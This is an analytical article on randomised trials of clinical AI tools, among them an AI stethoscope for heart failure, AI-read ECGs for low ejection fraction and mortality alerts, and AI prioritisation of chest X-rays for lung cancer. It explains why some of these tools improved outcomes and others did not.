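In heart failure, the heart cannot pump enough blood for the body's needs. Doctors often judge the heart's pumping strength by its ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat. They measure this with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. A low ejection fraction may cause no symptoms for years, and drugs can slow the damage, so early diagnosis should help. Software can detect signs of a low ejection fraction in an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, even when a cardiologist sees nothing unusual.

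Some physicians never opened the chatbots, so the chatbots could not help them. A large British trial of heart software had the same problem. Two earlier trials, in the United States and Taiwan, avoided it by running the software automatically.

### An AI stethoscope in 205 general practices

In the UK, 70–80% of new heart failure diagnoses are made only after an emergency hospital admission, although most of these patients had already seen a general practitioner (GP). Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2025) cite this figure in the protocol for *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, a trial that tested whether an AI stethoscope could help GPs find these patients sooner. Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) published the results under the same title in The Lancet.

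The device works as an ordinary stethoscope but also records heart sounds and a simple ECG. The clinician holds it against the upper left chest for 15 seconds, and an app on the clinician's own phone sends the recording to three algorithms. One gives a yes-or-no answer on whether the ejection fraction is 40% or lower. The others do the same for heart valve disease and for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that can lead to a stroke. All three had regulatory approval.

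Accuracy studies make such devices look promising. *Artificial intelligence in early heart failure detection*, a review, reports an area under the curve of 0.85 for detecting a low ejection fraction in 2,960 US adults. *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined*, by Hinze, describes a 2026 study in which an AI stethoscope had a sensitivity of 92.3% for the heart sounds of valve disease, compared with 46.2% for a traditional one. Its specificity was lower, at 86.9% compared with 95.6%. Only 13 of the 357 patients had such sounds, so the difference in sensitivity is between 12 patients detected and 6. Trained study staff used the AI stethoscope, so the study also could not show how well GPs would do with it.

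TRICORDER randomised whole practices (cluster randomisation). The researchers gave the stethoscopes and one training session to 96 practices with 701,933 registered patients, while another 109 practices, with 851,242 patients, carried on as usual. Clinicians chose when to use the device, and regional health bodies approved a guideline for following up positive results. The researchers counted new diagnoses of heart failure in health service records over 12 months.

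The stethoscopes did not increase diagnoses of heart failure. The rate of new diagnoses in the practices that had them was 0.94 times the rate in the others (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). The share of diagnoses made in the community, rather than through a hospital admission, did not change detectably either. Hinze reports that the trial also found no significant increase in diagnoses of atrial fibrillation or valve disease.

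### What 12,725 examinations could change

Clinicians recorded 12,725 examinations with the AI stethoscope. Even if each examination was of a different person, they covered 1.8% of the patients registered at those practices. If these patients had the same risk of heart failure as everyone else and the device doubled their diagnoses, total diagnoses at the practices would rise by only 1.8%. The trial could not have distinguished such a small change from chance.

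In reality, the examined patients were probably at higher risk. Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* describes them as having shown symptoms of heart failure. The higher their usual risk, the more a doubling among them would raise the total. The table gives hypothetical cases, all with a reach of 1.8%.

| Usual risk of examined patients | Their share of expected diagnoses | Rate ratio for all patients if the device doubled their diagnoses |
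|---|---|---|
| Same as average | 1.8% | 1.02 |
| 3 times average | 5.4% | 1.05 |
| 5 times average | 9.1% | 1.09 |
| 10 times average | 18.1% | 1.18 |

The trial's confidence interval ends at 1.02, so a true doubling fits the randomised result comfortably only if doctors examined people of roughly average risk, which seems unlikely. Low reach explains why a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed, but it is a weaker explanation for missing a very large one.

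The ratio itself is somewhat uncertain. Medcalf, in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, reports 1,342 new cases in the stethoscope practices and 1,984 in the others. Dividing each count by the number of patients registered in that group gives a ratio of about 0.82. The published 0.94 presumably reflects an adjustment for differences between the practices, and an imperfect adjustment could hide a small effect. The trial also counted every type of heart failure, including types with a normal ejection fraction, which the algorithm is not designed to detect. The researchers chose this broad outcome because GPs' records often do not specify the type.

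Doctors used the device more than the researchers had planned for, averaging about 133 examinations per practice per year against the 60 in the protocol. But the researchers also aimed to detect a rise in diagnoses of roughly a quarter across all registered patients. With 100 practices of average size and the expected rate of heart failure, about one examination in 40 would have had to uncover a case that usual care missed. The planned level of use was probably too low for the chosen outcome, even if no practice had lost interest.

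### Why the patients who were examined had more diagnoses

Medcalf reports that patients examined with the AI stethoscope had nearly twice as many new diagnoses of heart failure as patients who were not, and three times as many irregular rhythms detected. Hinze adds that the researchers matched examined patients to similar people in the control group, and that the examined patients were also diagnosed sooner. These results are encouraging, but patients were not randomly assigned to be examined, so other differences between the two groups could help explain them.

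Doctors chose which patients to examine. They are more likely to listen to the heart of someone who is breathless or has swollen ankles, and such a person is more likely to have heart failure whatever stethoscope the doctor uses. If the researchers had handed out ordinary stethoscopes that only counted each use, the patients examined with them would presumably also have had more heart failure than the rest.

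Matching can remove some of this difference, but researchers can match people only on what the records contain. Two people may have the same age, sex and previous illnesses, but one may have been struggling to climb the stairs while the other felt well. The doctor who chose to examine the first may have been about to order a blood test for heart failure anyway.

An intention-to-treat analysis avoids this problem by comparing everyone in the groups to which they were randomised, whether or not anyone used the tool on them. The researchers assigned the stethoscopes to practices at random, so the two groups should differ only by chance in how many breathless patients they have. But the estimate then includes all the patients whom nobody examined with the device. It is the right estimate for a health service deciding whether to hand out stethoscopes in this way, but it is much less informative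 about what happens when a doctor uses one.

A fairer way to study the second question in the same trial may be to compare all patients with recorded breathlessness in both groups of practices, including those who were not examined with the device. This would focus on people who might benefit while keeping most of the protection of randomisation. The comparison would still be biased if training doctors to use the stethoscope led them to record breathlessness more often.

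### Why doctors used the stethoscope less over time

The 972 clinicians who used the device averaged about 13 examinations each over the year. Mihir Kelshiker, one of the trial's leaders, told Medcalf that use declined in some practices because the device "added extra steps to routine care" and worked poorly with electronic records. A doctor had to have the app ready on a phone, connect it to the stethoscope and make a clean recording within a short appointment.

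The protocol had listed the risk that practices might stop using the stethoscope because the trial did not require them to use it. It also listed possible remedies, including repeat training and a connection to the electronic record. Requiring every doctor to use the stethoscope would have produced more examinations, but the result would then have applied only to a health service that could enforce the same rule.

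Examining more patients might also have achieved less than the arithmetic suggests. A GP who suspects heart failure orders a blood test for a hormone that a strained heart releases, and the result determines how urgently the patient gets an echocardiogram. An AI flag does not shorten the queue, and according to the protocol, only about 10% of patients complete this pathway on time.

Dannii Dougherty of Australia's National Heart Foundation, whom Hinze quotes, suggests building the device into record systems and aiming it at patients at higher risk. A trial in Nigeria that used an AI stethoscope to screen for weak hearts during and after pregnancy gives some support to the second idea. The review *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* reports that detection was 4.1% with screening, compared with 2.0% with standard care. The researchers assigned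 screening as the treatment, so the result did not depend on doctors remembering to use an optional tool.

### EAGLE: software that read every ECG

The American trial, EAGLE, needed no new device or extra step to obtain a result because it used ECGs that doctors had already ordered for other reasons. In *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction*, Yao, Rushlow and colleagues (2021) report randomising 120 primary care teams, whose 22,641 adult patients had no previous diagnosis of heart failure. The software read every ECG but sent results only to clinicians in the intervention group, with a recommendation to consider an echocardiogram when the risk looked high.

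Within 90 days, doctors newly diagnosed an ejection fraction of 50% or lower in 2.1% of patients in the intervention group and 1.6% in the control group (odds ratio 1.32, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.61). The difference is about one extra diagnosis for every 200 patients who had an ECG.

The software flagged about 6% of patients. It also ran silently in the control group, so Yao and colleagues could compare flagged patients whose doctors saw the flag with flagged patients whose doctors did not. The software picked the patients in both groups by the same rule, which solves much of the problem with the user analysis in TRICORDER. Of the flagged patients, 19.5% received a new diagnosis when their doctors saw the flag, compared with 14.5% when their doctors did not.

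EAGLE also recorded how often doctors ordered echocardiograms for flagged patients. Doctors who saw the flag ordered them for 49.6% of these patients, compared with 38.1% in the control group. The 692 flagged patients in the intervention group had about 80 more scans and 35 more diagnoses than they would have had at the control group's rates. Echocardiogram use across all patients hardly changed. About half of the flagged patients still had no scan, so the trial could not show how many of them had a low ejection fraction.

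EAGLE measured diagnoses, not survival or hospital admissions. *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Thao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used linked evidence to estimate the benefit to patients. It combined the trial's results with a model in which 9.8% of untreated patients with a low ejection fraction develop symptomatic heart failure each year, compared with 6.5% of treated patients. The estimated benefit was 0.014 quality-adjusted life years per person screened, or about five days in full health, at a cost of $27,858 per quality-adjusted life year gained.

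An average of five days would come from a large benefit for a few people and none for most. The estimate is plausible, since the drugs have evidence from their own trials and about 95% of the patients diagnosed in EAGLE received at least one prescription. But it assumes that people diagnosed with the software's help benefit as much as people in those drug trials. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026) rated EAGLE as having "some concerns" about bias, as it did every randomised trial in the review.

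A later trial in Taiwan found a similar rise in diagnoses. Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, randomised 13,631 inpatients whose doctors were not cardiologists. New diagnoses of a low ejection fraction within 30 days rose from 1.1% to 1.5% (hazard ratio 1.50, 95% CI 1.11–2.03).

The alerts seem to have worked differently there. Doctors who received them ordered no more echocardiograms than the control group, but among flagged patients who had one, 34.2% had a low ejection fraction, compared with 20.2% in the control group. They also consulted cardiologists about 29.3% of flagged patients, compared with 23.5% in the control group. Perhaps the cardiologists helped choose whom to scan, although Tsai and colleagues looked at consultations only after seeing the other results.

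Another weakness is that the trial departed from its original plan, which was to count ejection fractions of 35% or lower over 90 days among 84,000 patients at several hospitals. The researchers changed the outcome, shortened the follow-up and used only one hospital. They did not update the public registration until October 2024, well after the patients had been treated. Such changes make a chance finding more likely, though the result is similar to EAGLE's, which is some reassurance.

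### Warnings and deaths in Taiwanese hospitals

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, used AI to estimate from an ECG how likely a patient was to die, rather than to name a disease. The trial included 15,965 patients in emergency departments and hospital wards, under the care of 39 doctors. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review, notes that the researchers randomised individual patients, so the same doctor could have patients in both groups.

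The software flagged patients whose scores exceeded those of 95% of a reference population. Hospital patients are sicker than that population, so about 10% of them crossed the threshold. *Can EKGs read by AI save lives?* (Merschel, 2023) reports that when a flagged patient was in the intervention group, the doctor received a text message within minutes. Doctors could also see the reports of low-risk patients, but received no warnings about them.

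Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the intervention group had died, compared with 4.3% in the control group. The hazard ratio, which compares the two groups' rates of death, was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). If the warnings caused the difference, they prevented about one death for every 140 patients who had an ECG. The confidence interval almost reaches 1, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

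The difference between high-risk and low-risk patients makes a real effect more believable. Among patients with high-risk ECGs, the hazard ratio was 0.69 (0.53–0.90). Low-risk patients, whose doctors got no warnings, did about equally well in both groups. This comparison is as strong as the comparison of flagged patients in EAGLE, because the researchers planned it in advance and the software scored patients in both groups.

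The result for deaths from heart disease is harder to believe. Among high-risk patients, 0.2% in the intervention group died of a cardiac cause, compared with 2.4% in the control group, a hazard ratio of 0.07 (confidence interval 0.01 to 0.56). If each group had about 800 high-risk patients, that is about 2 deaths against 19. The researchers also did not adjust their analyses of individual causes of death for multiple comparisons. The warnings may well have prevented some cardiac deaths, but a reduction of more than 90% is probably an overestimate.

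These 17 or so cardiac deaths would also account for only about a third of the difference of roughly 55 in total deaths. High scores in the control group predicted deaths from cancer and sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection) as well as heart disease. The software seems to have detected severe illness in general more than any particular heart problem.

### What doctors did after a warning

Chin Lin, one of the researchers, told Merschel that nobody knew in advance what doctors should do after a warning, so the researchers asked them to take it seriously and choose the best care themselves. High-risk patients in the intervention group received more intensive care than those in the control group. Lin thought that patients with less obvious signs of illness benefited most, since doctors would already have been worried about the others.

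This account is plausible, but the exact mechanism remains unclear, according to the trial's abstract. Rohan Khera, a Yale cardiologist who was not involved, suggested to Merschel that extra attention might matter more than the prediction: "If a group is closely watched and tested, they tend to do better." Which explanation is right matters to hospitals, though not to patients, because a cheaper warning might work as well. The AI's scores rose with patients' heart rates and with an ordinary early-warning score based on vital signs. A trial that randomised doctors' warnings between the AI score and the ordinary one could show whether the AI added anything.

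Randomising patients under the same doctors could also bias the result in either direction. Doctors who learned from the warnings to look more closely at certain ECGs might have treated their control patients better too, which would make the benefit look smaller. But intensive care beds and doctors' time are limited. If a warning led doctors to give a bed to one patient instead of an equally ill patient in the control group, the trial would record a larger benefit than the hospital as a whole received. Randomising hospitals or wards would avoid most of this bias.

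The software may also work better at the trial's hospitals than it would elsewhere. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application* (2025), a review by several of the same researchers, gives an area under the curve for predicting death within a year of 0.894 at the hospital that developed the software and 0.858 at another. On two public sets of ECGs from elsewhere, it fell to about 0.69, though longer follow-up in those sets may explain part of the drop. Several of the trial's researchers may also profit from sales of the software outside Taiwan's military hospitals, so a trial by an independent group would be especially useful.

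The inpatient trial by Tsai and colleagues, from the same research group, also recorded deaths. After 30 days, 4.3% of patients in the intervention group and 4.5% in the control group had died (hazard ratio 1.00, 0.84–1.17). This makes it less likely that any AI warning about an ECG will save lives just by drawing attention to the patient. It does not refute the earlier result, because the 2025 software was used to detect a low ejection fraction, not to predict death.

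### Who saw the result, and how soon it mattered

The three main trials differ in so many ways that no single difference can explain their results, but comparing them narrows the possible explanations.

| | TRICORDER | EAGLE | Taiwanese mortality trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a patient got an AI result | A clinician chose to use the device | Software read each routine ECG | Software read each hospital ECG |
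| Who saw it | The clinician using the stethoscope | The clinician who ordered the ECG | The patient's hospital doctor, by text message if the risk was high |
| Usual next step | Blood test, then perhaps an echocardiogram | Echocardiogram | Closer monitoring and more intensive care |
| When the main danger lay ahead | Months or years | Often years | Within 90 days |
| Main result | No rise in heart failure diagnoses | Diagnoses of low ejection fraction rose from 1.6% to 2.1% | Deaths fell from 4.3% to 3.6% |

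TRICORDER and EAGLE probably had different results more because of how the software reached doctors than because of how well it reads a heart signal. Medical Xpress (2021) reports that the Mayo Clinic, which developed EAGLE's algorithm, had also licensed it to Eko, which makes the stethoscope used in TRICORDER. The versions differ because a stethoscope records a simpler ECG. But EAGLE's doctors received a result for every patient who had an ECG, while TRICORDER's doctors had to decide to look for one.

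A doctor still has to respond to automatic results, and whether they do depends partly on how often earlier warnings were right. In another Taiwanese trial, AI warned the cardiologist on duty when an ECG suggested a heart attack from a blocked artery. The 2025 review reports that 89.5% of these warnings were correct, compared with 12.9% for an older automated system. The warnings also came with an obvious next step. The median time from arrival to the procedure that reopens the artery fell from 96 to 82 minutes.

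Timing affects how easily a trial can detect a benefit. A patient likely to die within weeks can benefit from a change in care before a 90-day trial ends. A person with a slightly weak heart may gain just as much from early treatment, but over many years, after most trials have ended. The Taiwanese software's effect on deaths therefore does not, on its own, show that it is better than EAGLE's.

In a smaller trial in Taiwan, researchers warned doctors who were not cardiologists about 275 patients whose ECGs suggested atrial fibrillation, and compared these patients with 245 similar patients whose doctors received no warning. According to the 2025 review, 23.3% of the first group started anticoagulants, drugs that help prevent strokes, within 90 days, compared with 12.0% of the second. There was no significant difference between the groups in strokes or deaths. The drugs may still prevent strokes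 in some of these patients later, but detecting this would take a trial with many more people or several more years of follow-up.

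## AI prioritisation of chest X-rays for lung cancer: the LungIMPACT trial

Radiologists usually read X-rays in the order they arrive, so an X-ray that shows a tumour can wait for days behind normal ones. Software can analyse an X-ray within seconds and alert staff if it looks suspicious. LungIMPACT, a randomised trial at five English hospital trusts, tested whether these alerts lead to faster diagnosis of lung cancer. Radiologists reported X-rays sooner, but patients did not get their CT scans, diagnoses or treatment any sooner. The software analysed every X-ray automatically, so low use, a problem in the stethoscope trial, cannot explain this result.

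### From a GP's request to treatment

Most people with symptoms that could mean lung cancer have a chest X-ray first. People who cough up blood are the exception, according to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*. A GP requests the X-ray and a radiographer takes it. The patient usually goes home before anyone has studied the image. Later a radiologist, or a radiographer with extra training, writes a report. If the report raises suspicion of cancer, the patient needs a CT scan, which shows the lungs in much finer detail, and an urgent referral to a specialist clinic. Further tests, such as a biopsy, confirm the diagnosis, and specialists from several fields meet to agree on treatment.

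Under England's National Optimal Lung Cancer Pathway, a patient with a suspicious X-ray should have a CT scan within 72 hours, preferably on the same day. A separate standard allows 62 days from the GP's referral to the start of treatment. Scotland's pathway aims for treatment by day 42, according to *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*. Hospitals are often much slower than the 72-hour target. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026), which reports the LungIMPACT results in Nature Medicine, gives national medians for April 2025 of 2 days for a report on a chest X-ray requested by a GP and 15 days for a chest CT.

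English hospitals take about 2.2 million chest X-rays a year for GPs. In LungIMPACT, 0.6% of X-rays came from people who were then diagnosed with lung cancer, so a radiologist reads well over a hundred others for each X-ray from one of these patients. The software can assess an X-ray within 30 seconds, while the patient is still in the department. In principle, staff could then check the image and send the patient straight for a CT scan.

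### A trial that randomised days

The trial used Qure.ai's qXR, a program that looks for 29 kinds of abnormality. Between July 2023 and December 2024, the researchers randomly chose the weekdays on which prioritisation was switched on at each trust. On those days, an alert appeared on the reporting worklist whenever the software judged an X-ray abnormal. On the other weekdays, the software still read every X-ray, and radiologists could see its marks when they wrote the report. The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Does triage of chest X-rays with artificial intelligence shorten the time* (2023), describes the timing of the AI's information as the only difference between the groups.

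On prioritisation days, staff could ask patients to wait for the result and offer them a CT scan on the spot, but the trial did not require this, and each hospital followed its usual procedures. Because the researchers randomised days and did not seek individual consent, they could include nearly everyone a GP sent for a chest X-ray, and only one person opted out. They analysed 93,326 X-rays from 86,945 patients, 45,987 of them from prioritisation days.

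The table gives median times from the X-ray to each later step. The ratio compares geometric means, a type of average less affected by a few very long waits than the ordinary mean. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Time from X-ray to | Without prioritisation | With prioritisation | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 47.0 hours | 34.1 hours | 0.85 (0.83–0.87) |
| Any later CT scan | 53 days | 53 days | 0.97 (0.93–1.02) |
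| CT scan, where the report led to one | 7 days | 6 days | 1.02 (0.81–1.28) |
| Urgent cancer referral | 15 days | 14 days | 0.91 (0.80–1.03) |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days | 0.98 (0.83–1.16) |
| Start of treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days | 1.00 (0.84–1.19) |

The stage of the cancers at diagnosis did not differ detectably either.

### Thirteen hours out of 46 days

Prioritisation saved 13 hours on a typical report, about 1% of the 46 days to diagnosis. Even instant reports would have saved only about two days if every later step took as long as before. The researchers planned the trial to detect a reduction of 10 days, and the confidence interval for the effect on time to diagnosis runs from about a week shorter to about a week longer. Woznitza and colleagues write that the trial showed "conclusively" that prioritisation had no impact. The trial is strong evidence against a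 large benefit, but it was too small to detect a gain of half a day.

The 13 hours may also overstate what a hospital gains. Alerts do not add radiologists, so reading one X-ray earlier usually means reading another later. *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms* models a worklist in which radiologists read all the images the software flags before any others. In LungIMPACT, many reports took two days or more, so X-rays from days with and without prioritisation presumably waited in the same queue. Radiologists could then read a flagged X-ray from Tuesday before an unflagged one from Monday, which would lengthen waits in the comparison group and make prioritisation look better.

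Some of the patients who move down the list are ill. In LungIMPACT, the software judged the X-rays of 55 of the 558 people with lung cancer to be normal. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a review, lists such patients as an unsolved problem for AI triage. It also describes 38 studies of AI triage and gives the benefits as minutes saved before a report, such as 29.7 minutes for chest diseases. LungIMPACT found a much larger time saving at that step but no detectable gain after it.

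Few patients had a CT scan as quickly as the national pathway recommends. Of the 2,766 CT scans that patients had within two weeks of the X-ray, 172 (about 6%) took place on the same day and 477 (about 17%) within 72 hours. The same-day scans were split almost evenly between prioritisation days (88) and other days (84), as were those within 72 hours. UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays* compares these numbers with all 93,000 X-rays, which makes fast scans look rarer than they were, because most of those patients needed no scan.

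Nick Woznitza, who led the trial, says in the same statement: "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next." Someone has to tell the patient, find a CT appointment and a clinic slot, and put the case on the agenda of the specialists' meeting, and an alert about an X-ray doesn't speed up any of these steps.

Interviews with staff at the five trusts support this explanation. *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS* (Stavropoulou, Scarbrough and colleagues, 2026) describes one department that offered same-day CT before the software arrived, because it had 13 radiographers who could write reports. Staff there expected little from the alerts. At another hospital, a radiologist said there was no room for same-day scans and compared the effort to squeezing a balloon: "if we're doing those now, what are we not doing?" Patients described delays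 that the software cannot shorten because they came before the X-ray, when a GP had put their symptoms down to something else.

### The radioX trial: straight to CT without AI

In an earlier trial, radioX, staff roughly halved the time to diagnosis without AI. *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues, 2022) reports the trial, which randomised half-day sessions at one London hospital in 2017 and 2018. In some sessions, a radiographer reported each X-ray before the patient left and could request a same-day CT scan if the X-ray was suspicious. In the other sessions, radiographers aimed to report within 24 hours. The median time from X-ray to a diagnosis of lung cancer was 32 days with immediate reporting and 63 days without it.

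Quicker reports explain very little of this difference. The median time to a report, rounded to the hour, was zero in the immediate group and one hour in the other, but the difference by the end was a month. An earlier CT scan is the more likely cause. A patient who is still in the building can walk to the scanner, whereas one who has gone home needs a phone call or letter, perhaps another visit to the GP, and an appointment.

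A halving is probably an overestimate. The trial included only 49 lung cancers, and the evidence against chance was modest (p = 0.03). The slowest quarter of patients waited at least 70 days with immediate reporting and 78 without, so most of the gain went to people whose diagnosis was fairly quick anyway. The researchers also changed the main outcome from time to treatment to time to diagnosis, because the date of a diagnosis is easier to define. The halving does have some support from a neighbouring hospital with ordinary reporting, which also had a median of 63 days, although it contributed only 11 cancers.

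The LungIMPACT researchers decided not to require staff to act on each alert before the patient left, because the trial would then have tested a new pathway as well as the software. That was reasonable and makes the result easy to interpret, but the result applies only to hospitals that add alerts and change nothing else. A four-group trial, testing alerts and same-day CT separately, together and not at all, could show whether alerts help once a hospital can act on them. They might, because few hospitals have enough staff to report every X-ray while the patient waits, and software could pick out the ones to read immediately.

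Neither trial measured whether patients lived longer. Time to diagnosis is a surrogate outcome, though a reasonable one for lung cancer, because while patients wait, some tumours grow and some patients become too ill for treatment.

### Why CT seems to come after diagnosis

In the LungIMPACT results, the median time to a CT scan is longer than the median time to diagnosis, although the scan normally comes first, because the two figures cover different patients. The diagnosis figure covers 558 patients with lung cancer, while the CT figure covers 13,347 patients who had a valid CT scan at any point after their X-ray, including people who went to an emergency department months later with a different problem. In the records they checked by hand, the researchers found that the X-ray had not prompted any of the scans done more than 14 days later. Using that 14-day cut-off, about four-fifths of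 the scans were unrelated to the X-ray.

The researchers counted all the scans to catch a possible harm. If a normal AI result wrongly reassured a doctor, the patient's scan might come months late, and a count that stopped at two weeks would miss it. But including so many unrelated scans could also hide a real benefit, so they repeated the comparison using only scans done within 14 days. The median time to a scan was then 8 days in both groups.

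The counts behind that second comparison do differ. Of the 42,833 patients X-rayed on prioritisation days, 1,452 (3.4%) had a CT scan within 14 days, compared with 1,314 of 44,112 (3.0%) X-rayed on other days. A simple test suggests that chance would rarely produce such a gap, although the test does not account for the researchers randomising days rather than patients. The two groups had almost the same number of X-rays coded for CT referral, and the prioritisation group did not have more cancers (269 against 289). The alerts may have led to about 175 extra early scans that found no cancer, but the researchers had not planned this comparison.

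### No group without AI

Radiologists in LungIMPACT could see the software's marks on every day of the trial, so it cannot show whether AI helps them find more cancers than they would without it. Woznitza and colleagues acknowledge this, but say that measuring time to CT makes them more confident that AI would make no meaningful difference compared with no AI. It is hard to see why, because the trial had no comparison group without AI.

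Other studies have compared hospitals before and after they introduced such software, but the hospitals made so many other changes at the same time that the software's effect can't be isolated. The LungIMPACT paper describes a Scottish evaluation in which the average time to treatment fell from 58 to 51 days, but the hospital had also added a radiologist, administrative support and someone to guide patients through the pathway. At an English trust, the time from X-ray to CT fell from 6 to 3.6 days after an extensive reorganisation.

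The British government is nevertheless expanding the technology. The Department of Health and Social Care's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* (2026) announced £20 million in June to put chest X-ray software in every English trust by 2029, and calls the technology proven. Its main evidence is that radiologists now analyse scans in four days on average, compared with eight before for the most complex cases. This is the same step that got faster in LungIMPACT, and the comparison seems to be between all scans now and only the hardest ones before. LungIMPACT did not test the software as a second pair of eyes for radiologists, which is how the government describes it. The trial therefore does not show that the programme will fail, but it does show that faster reports alone are poor evidence of faster treatment.

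Another study of prioritisation with the same software may help. The University of Glasgow's *The RADICAL Study* describes a study of 87,000 X-rays from nine hospitals, with a year of follow-up. The achievements listed so far concern feasibility and lessons for deployment, and four of the study's six papers are still being written.

### Cancers on X-rays that radiologists reported as normal

If AI does help diagnose lung cancer earlier, the benefit may come from tumours that radiologists overlook. The LungIMPACT researchers grouped the 558 patients with cancer by whether the radiologist's report, the software, both or neither had classed the X-ray as abnormal.

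| Report | Software | Patients | Median days to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 450 | 38 |
| Abnormal | Normal | 22 | 50 |
| Normal | Abnormal | 53 | 106 |
| Normal | Normal | 33 | 177 |

The 53 patients whose X-rays only the software flagged waited more than two months longer than those whose X-rays both the software and a clinician called abnormal. If a CT scan soon after the X-ray could have found their tumours, some might have started treatment at an earlier stage. The researchers want to study these cases urgently.

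The 53 cannot all be counted as cancers that the software found and radiologists missed. "Abnormal" covers any finding, so in some patients the software may have flagged an enlarged heart and not the tumour. The researchers know of only a few cases in which the person who wrote the report had definitely made an error. Radiologists in both groups could also see the flags when they wrote their reports but did not act on them, so these cases are partly a failure of the way the software and the radiologist worked together. The researchers thought of this analysis only after the trial. Small or hidden tumours may also take longer to diagnose whatever anyone does with the X-ray.

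Ordering a CT scan for every flag would catch more of these patients but require many more scans. Expert reviewers rejected 5,783 of the software's nodule flags. Of these, 150 came from patients who were later diagnosed with lung cancer, though the report did mention other signs for some of them. Scanning everyone behind the 5,783 flags would have required roughly twice as many CT scans as patients in the trial had within two weeks for any reason. *AI-Assisted Routine Chest X-Rays May Expand Opportunities for Lung Cancer Detection* (Cipriano, 2026) reports that a multinational study found 209 undiagnosed lung cancers using AI on nearly 500,000 routine X-rays, or about one in 2,400. Interpreting that count also requires knowing how many healthy people were scanned for each cancer found and what happened to the patients afterwards.

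### An accuracy table made of disagreements

The LungIMPACT paper also gives sensitivity and specificity for each type of finding, but only for X-rays on which the software's findings differed from the report on at least one point. There were 28,261 of these, and reviewers checked 26,505. The table leaves out about 65,000 X-rays on which the two agreed, so its figures, such as the 40% specificity for opacities (cloudy patches in the lung), cannot be used as benchmark scores.

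Most of the missing X-rays were presumably normal. For opacities, the table has 7,651 correct negatives and 11,284 false positives, which gives a specificity of 40%. If the software and the radiologist had correctly agreed that 60,000 more X-rays had no opacity, specificity would be about 86%. Sensitivity could rise or fall, since the table leaves out both the opacities that everyone found and those that everyone missed.

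The reviews can still be used to estimate the work that disagreements create. Experts found something that needed action on 4,994 of the 26,505 X-rays they checked, and nothing to act on in the other 21,511. (The 6,750 in the paper's abstract seems to include the 1,756 disagreements that nobody reviewed.) Radiologists told the researchers that they could dismiss most false flags quickly, but Stavropoulou and colleagues found that radiographers tended to go along with a flag even when they suspected it was wrong, because they would be responsible for a missed cancer. One feared a rise in CT referrals.

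### Emergency doctors who ordered more scans

A simulation with 231 emergency doctors in Türkiye gives some support to that fear. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca expected AI to reduce unnecessary CT scans for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung (*Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, 2026). Each doctor looked at 20 chest X-rays, half showing a collapse, first without the software's marks and then with them. The share of answers favouring a CT scan rose from 8.1% to 26.7%.

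Many of these extra scans would have been worthwhile. In 211 of the 339 cases where the doctor had first missed a small collapse, the software's mark led the doctor to request a scan. Among X-rays without a collapse, the share for which doctors requested a scan rose much less, from 7.1% to 12.8%. But the study included only X-rays that the software had read correctly, so it could not measure how many scans doctors would order because of false alarms.

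The size of the increase is also doubtful. Before the doctors saw the marks, they answered whether the lung had collapsed, and could request a CT scan only by saying they were unsure. Afterwards they answered a direct question about a scan, so a doctor who was sure of a collapse and wanted a scan anyway would count as a new request. About 30% of the pairs of answers contradicted each other. Without these, the rise was from 11.5% to 16.7%, with no clear increase for X-rays without a collapse. Although requests rose, 80% of the doctors said at the end of the survey that such software could reduce unnecessary CT scans.

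### Longer queues for other patients

Extra scans can delay everyone when a scanner is already busy. In the simplest model of a queue, with requests arriving at random and scans of varying length, the average time from request to finished scan is

1 ÷ (scans possible per day − requests per day)

days. Take an invented scanner that can do 20 scans a day. With 18 requests a day, patients wait half a day on average. With 19 they wait a full day, and with 19.5 they wait two. One more request a day, an increase of about 6%, doubles the wait for all patients, including those whose X-rays never went through any software. Real departments book appointments and can add evening sessions, so their waits do not follow this formula exactly, but they also rise steeply as spare capacity runs out.

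The best evidence of such delays comes from NHS-Galleri, a large screening trial of a blood test for cancer that ran in 8 of England's 21 cancer regions. *Cancer Diagnostic Delay Rates Associated With a Population-Based Screening Trial* (Mann and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.9 million people whom doctors had referred for suspected cancer of the head and neck, lung, or upper digestive tract. In the first six months, the share who waited more than 28 days for an answer rose from 28.6% to 29.6% in the trial regions and fell from 28.9% to 26.3% elsewhere. After adjustment, the difference between these changes was 3.4 percentage points, and in the next six months it was 4.8 points. Later differences were small enough to be due to chance.

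The regions were not randomised, so something else may have slowed diagnosis in those eight. But referrals for these cancers rose there in the first six months, which is consistent with the blood test adding patients to a queue with little spare capacity. Mann and colleagues call the effect modest.

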